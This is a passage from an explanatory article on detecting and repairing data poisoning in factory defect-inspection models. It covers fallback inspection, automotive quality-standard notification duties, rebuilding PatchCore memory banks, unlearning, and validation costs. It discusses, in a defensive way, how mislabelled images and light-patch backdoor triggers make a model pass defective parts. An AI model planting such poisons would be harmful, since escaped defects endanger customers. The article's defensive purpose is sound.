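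The poisoning is hard to notice because the only visible change is that the model catches 88 defects a day instead of 98, and the daily count varies by about ten through chance alone. The drop would stand out in a two-week average, but a manager might well think the line was producing fewer defects.

The 12% miss rate is also an average across all defects. If one type of crack makes up a tenth of all defects, a model that misses every crack of that type and 2% of the other defects has a miss rate of about 12%.

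### Stopping the escapes

When a customer returns a cracked part, the plant should first stop relying on the model, even before it knows what went wrong. It could inspect parts manually instead, but at 15 seconds each, 20,000 parts a day would take 83 hours of work, or more than ten full-time inspectors. Human inspectors can also miss up to 25% of certain types of defect. If they missed that share of all defects, 25 a day would escape, about twice as many as with the poisoned model.

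A better use of the inspectors is to keep the model's rejections and have people check only the parts it passes. This takes almost the same labour, and if they miss a quarter of the 12 defects the model passes each day, three escape.

If the plant has kept a version of the model from before the poisoning, going back to it is far cheaper. The plant tests that version on the original picture of the returned part. If it detects the crack, the plant can probably switch to it the same day. Escapes then drop to about two a day without extra inspectors.

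Car-parts makers may need permission for either substitute. According to Advisera's *Alternative controls and control plan*, the car industry's quality standard, IATF 16949, requires a plant to keep a list of alternative control methods, get the customer's approval for them, and return to the normal method as soon as possible. A plant that wants an old model as its fallback should therefore get it approved in advance. According to DEKRA's *Delta-Analysis IATF 16949:2016 vs. ISO/TS 16949:2009*, people with authority to prevent a release must also always be available.

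### Which parts are suspect

The standard's traceability rules require clear start and stop points for affected products, as DEKRA notes. Here the period starts when the plant began using the first poisoned version of the model, which may be weeks before the line made the returned part, and ends when the plant stopped using the model.

Running the old image through the saved model versions, as in tracing, also shows when the faulty inspections began. If version 12 detects the crack and version 13 misses it, the suspect parts are those inspected by version 13. The plant can list them only if it recorded which version inspected each serial number. Otherwise it has to treat as suspect every part inspected since the last date on which it can show that the inspection worked.

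In this example, about 1.2 million parts are suspect. Checking them all by hand would take 5,000 hours, and most have left the plant. But if the plant kept its images of them, it can run those through the earlier version of the model. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) measured 119 milliseconds per image for PatchCore on a Jetson, a small computer suited to factory use. At that speed, one Jetson would process 1.2 million images in about 40 hours.

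If the earlier version catches the 600 extra escapes and also flags 0.5% of the good parts, or about 6,000, a person must review 6,600 pictures, which takes 27.5 hours at 15 seconds each. The review produces a list of roughly 600 serial numbers, so customers can look for those parts instead of quarantining 1.2 million. The other 120 escapes remain undetected because a clean model misses them too.

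Some cases can't be settled from the saved pictures. If a patch of light made the model miss a crack, the light may also hide the crack in the picture, and then somebody has to find and examine the part itself.

### What the standards require after delivery

Both standards cover defects that a plant finds after delivery. *Supplier Proactive Communication*, a presentation by the engine maker Cummins for its suppliers, quotes the relevant clauses. ISO 9001 requires action appropriate to the defect and its effect. The plant can correct the product, contain it or take it back, inform the customer, or get authorisation for the product to be accepted as it is. It must recheck corrected products and record the defect, the actions and who decided on them.

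ISO 9001 lists informing the customer as one option among several, but IATF 16949 requires a plant that has shipped a defective product to notify the customer immediately and follow up with detailed documentation.

ISO replaced the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 in September 2026. ISO 9001 Checklist's *8.7 Control of Nonconforming Outputs* lists the same options for the new edition. The second edition of IATF 16949 is due in mid-2027, according to IATF France's *New IATF Stakeholder Communiqué* (2026), so the 2016 edition still applies.

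Some customers are stricter. Cummins requires immediate notification if defective products "may have shipped". After a poisoned model passes bad parts, the plant at first knows of one cracked part and only suspects hundreds more, so it would have to notify Cummins before the 27.5 hours of checking. If a supplier reports the shipment itself, Cummins counts only the defective parts already used in production against it. A supplier with 600 bad parts in the supply chain therefore has a reason to report quickly, before more of them are used.

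These clauses apply to the parts rather than the inspection software, so a plant that repaired its model perfectly but told nobody about the parts already shipped would still be in breach of IATF 16949.

### Identifying the poison without a deadline

Once an earlier version of the model is inspecting parts, the plant can take a week to trace the poison without adding to the 600 escapes. It should use some of that time to confirm that poisoning is the cause. In tests on turbine blades, Zhou, Ang and colleagues (*From Method-Centric Optimisation to Failure-Oriented Robustness*, 2026) found that a remedy's benefit depended on whether it addressed the main source of failure. They did not test poisoning, but removing training images likewise won't help if the cause is a dirty lens.

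If the plant adds pictures of passed parts to its training data, the "good" folder could have gained pictures of up to 720 defective parts in those 60 days, more than 14 times the original 50 wrong labels. These newer errors may now be the main problem, and a repair limited to the original 50 would leave them in the next model's training data.

The recheck of released parts has already found about 600 defective ones. Relabelling their pictures as defective would give the plant about 600 correct examples of the defects its model misses, compared with 50 wrong labels. Since wrong labels do the most harm where they outnumber correct ones, the new examples might outweigh any undiscovered wrong labels. This would not work for a backdoor unless the new pictures contain the trigger.

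### Rebuilding a memory bank

A memory-bank detector such as PatchCore is the easiest model to repair. Its network doesn't change when the plant builds the bank, so a defective training image affects only the bank and perhaps the threshold. If the plant deletes the image, rebuilds the bank from the remaining images and sets the threshold again, the deleted image no longer affects the detector.

The plant has to repeat the subsampling as well. Suppose each feature is a single number, good patches lie at 0, 5 and 10, and a scratch lies at 30. The bank holds three features, and subsampling starts with 0 and then repeatedly adds the feature farthest from those already stored. It adds 30, then 10. Deleting the scratch leaves 0 and 10, so a good part at 5 is 5 away from the nearest stored feature, and a detector with a distance limit of 3 rejects it. Rebuilding the bank without the scratch gives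 0, 10 and 5, and the part passes.

Defects take up a good deal of space in real banks. Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, made 5% of the training images defective and built banks that kept 1% of all patches. Between 16% and 41% of the defective patches ended up in the bank, depending on the dataset and the network, and these patches made up about 4% to 9% of the bank.

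Deletion is exact only for the images the plant has found, and the subsampling will favour any defective patch that it has overlooked.

If the integrator has deleted the training images, the plant can edit the memory bank itself. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) found that removing the stored features nearest to a missed defect had almost no effect. But their banks were built only from good parts, so there were no defective features to remove. The result is therefore weak evidence about a poisoned bank, where the nearest feature may well come from the cracked training part that caused the miss.

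Their other experiment suggests a way to start over when a plant distrusts its whole dataset. They built banks from only ten verified good images, then added features from good parts that the detector had wrongly rejected. For the median product, this closed 66% of the gap to a bank built from the full training set. The corrections came from the benchmark's labels, so they were always right. On a real line, an operator who mistakenly marked a cracked part as good would add the crack's features to a very small bank.

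### Retraining a classifier or unlearning in a large model

A small classifier can usually be retrained quickly. Goel and colleagues needed 50 minutes to retrain on 50,000 small photographs, and the weld classifier had only about 10,000 simple frames. The computer beside the line may be too weak to train a model, but a server can do it instead. According to *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, training anomaly detectors with gradients can take hundreds of passes through the data and far more memory than inspection does.

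Dampening took Goel and colleagues under two minutes, which saved 48 minutes. Even if the line worked around the clock and the poisoned model kept running for those 48 minutes, the model would cause only about a third of an extra escape on average. If an earlier version of the model ran instead, the time saved would make almost no difference.

Approval takes much longer than training. Abbas and colleagues write that correcting a model in regulated manufacturing can take weeks to months of escalation, retraining and revalidation. A model repaired by unlearning needs the same validation as a retrained one, and perhaps more, because damage to its other abilities is harder to predict.

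Approximate unlearning saves more time when the model is large and retraining takes days. It could also help when the plant can no longer get the training data, but most approximate methods need the original images too.

*Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) proposes MUNKEY, a model built for deletion. It stores a separate set of learned numbers for each training image in an external memory and looks up the entries for similar images when it evaluates a new one. Deleting an image's entry makes the model forget that image, without needing the image itself or any retraining.

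MUNKEY could suit privacy requests better than it suits poisoning removal. It is meant to keep details of individual images in its memory and general patterns in its fixed weights. A trigger that appears in 50 images is a general pattern, so the weights may learn it, and deleting their 50 memory entries could leave the backdoor in place. Laguna and colleagues describe the separation as a tendency of the design, not a guarantee.

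### Testing the repair and putting it into service

A repaired model has to pass tests on ordinary parts and on the parts that exposed the problem. For the ordinary test, 100 verified defects are enough to distinguish a model that still misses 12% of defects from a clean model that misses 2%. If the plant accepts a model that misses at most five of the 100, the model with the 12% miss rate has about a 1.5% chance of passing, and the clean model has about the same chance of failing.

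The second test uses the returned part and some of the 600 recovered escapes, which the plant must keep out of the new training set. If these parts show several types of defect, the plant should count the misses for each type. For a backdoor, the test must also include cracked parts with the trigger, and sound parts with the trigger to check that the new model doesn't reject everything under a lamp.

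The plant can then run the repaired model alongside the earlier version for a few days and have a person check every part that only the earlier version rejects. Under the same assumptions as before, comparing the poisoned model with the earlier version would have given that person about 110 parts a day to check, ten with real defects and 100 good. Checking them would take less than half an hour. If the plant had done this when it installed the poisoned model, it would probably have seen the problem on the first day.

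This check misses poison that both versions learned, and it can't reveal a backdoor while the trigger is absent. But it doesn't require a hypothesis about how the data went wrong, and it works on parts that haven't left the factory.

### The costs side by side

| | Curation before training | Removal after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes prevented | Up to 600 | None of the first 600, but ten for each further day the poisoned model would have run |
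| Labour | About an hour to check the flagged images, repeated for each new dataset | About 28 hours to recheck pictures, plus tracing, repair and validation |
| Good data lost | Little if a person checks the flags, but possibly many rare images if software deletes them | Little if the list of poisoned images is accurate |
| Knowledge of the poison | No specific suspicion needed, but the check must suit the type of poison | At least one failure that the poison caused |
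| Unsuspected poison | Partial protection | None until somebody notices a failure |

The hour of labour comes from the earlier example, in which a screen flagged 244 images and found 45 of the 50 wrong labels. That hour can prevent up to 600 escapes if the dataset is poisoned, but the plant doesn't know before training whether it is, so it has to screen every version. If one dataset version in 100 has a problem this serious, the plant spends about 100 hours to prevent 600 escapes, or ten minutes per escape. If it's one in 10,000, each prevented escape takes almost 17 hours.

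Nobody knows how often inspection datasets are deliberately poisoned, and surveys of practitioners are too vague to provide an estimate. The main reason to curate is therefore ordinary labelling mistakes, which are surely more common than sabotage and which many of the checks for poisoning will also find.

Automatic cleaning saves the hour but can discard good data. Chae and colleagues scored each training image by how well patches from other images could reproduce it, and kept only the half that scored best. This removed practically all the contamination from the bank. It also raised pixel-level average precision, a measure of how well a detector picks out defective pixels, by 0.4 to 4.3 points on average. But average precision rose in only 89 of 162 comparisons on individual products, so a plant that makes one product would have little better than an even chance of gaining.

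Keeping 80% of the images gave a better average than keeping half in all 12 comparisons, even though the bank was usually slightly dirtier. When Chae and colleagues discarded half of a clean training set, the score fell by 0.9 points, so keeping only half evidently removes useful data too. *TailedCore* (2025) reports that cleaning by outlier score discarded most of the patches from kinds of product with few training images, which would include the brackets from a second supplier.

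Removal has a great advantage over curation because it starts from a known failure. A curator who spends 15 seconds on each of the 10,000 training images needs almost 42 hours and doesn't know which defect to look for. After a customer returns a cracked bracket, an engineer can start with the 80 training images of that type of crack and review them in 20 minutes. A known failure can also lead the engineer to poisoned images that label checks can't catch, such as correctly labelled welds with a patch of light.

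However, investigating one failure uncovers only one problem. If a second type of crack is also mislabelled, the plant cannot detect this from the returned bracket and will find out when another customer reports a failure.

### Where the next hour should go

If there is no known failure, there is nothing to remove, and the next hour should go to curation. Reviewers can start with the labels that changed from "defective" to "good" since the last version of the dataset. Checking 50 of these takes under 13 minutes. A second person can then label the rarest dangerous defects, where a few mistakes can make up most of the labels. Once reviewers stop finding errors, their time is better spent comparing the new model with the old one on the line.

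After a confirmed escape, the first hour should go to replacing the model and calling the customer. Rechecking released parts comes next, because it finds about 22 defective parts per hour of image review. Tracing and repair can wait until after the recheck if the fallback is sound.

A quick repair is much more valuable when the plant has no sound earlier version of the model to fall back on. Suppose retraining will take a week. Running the poisoned model for that week causes 70 extra escapes, and an unlearning method that removes half of the added misses would prevent 35 of them. The plant would first have to test whether the method harms detection of the other defect types, and keep people checking the passed parts meanwhile.

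Once the plant has traced the poisoning to a labeller, a camera or a week in March, it should go back to curation and check everything else from that source, including data used to train models that seem to be working.
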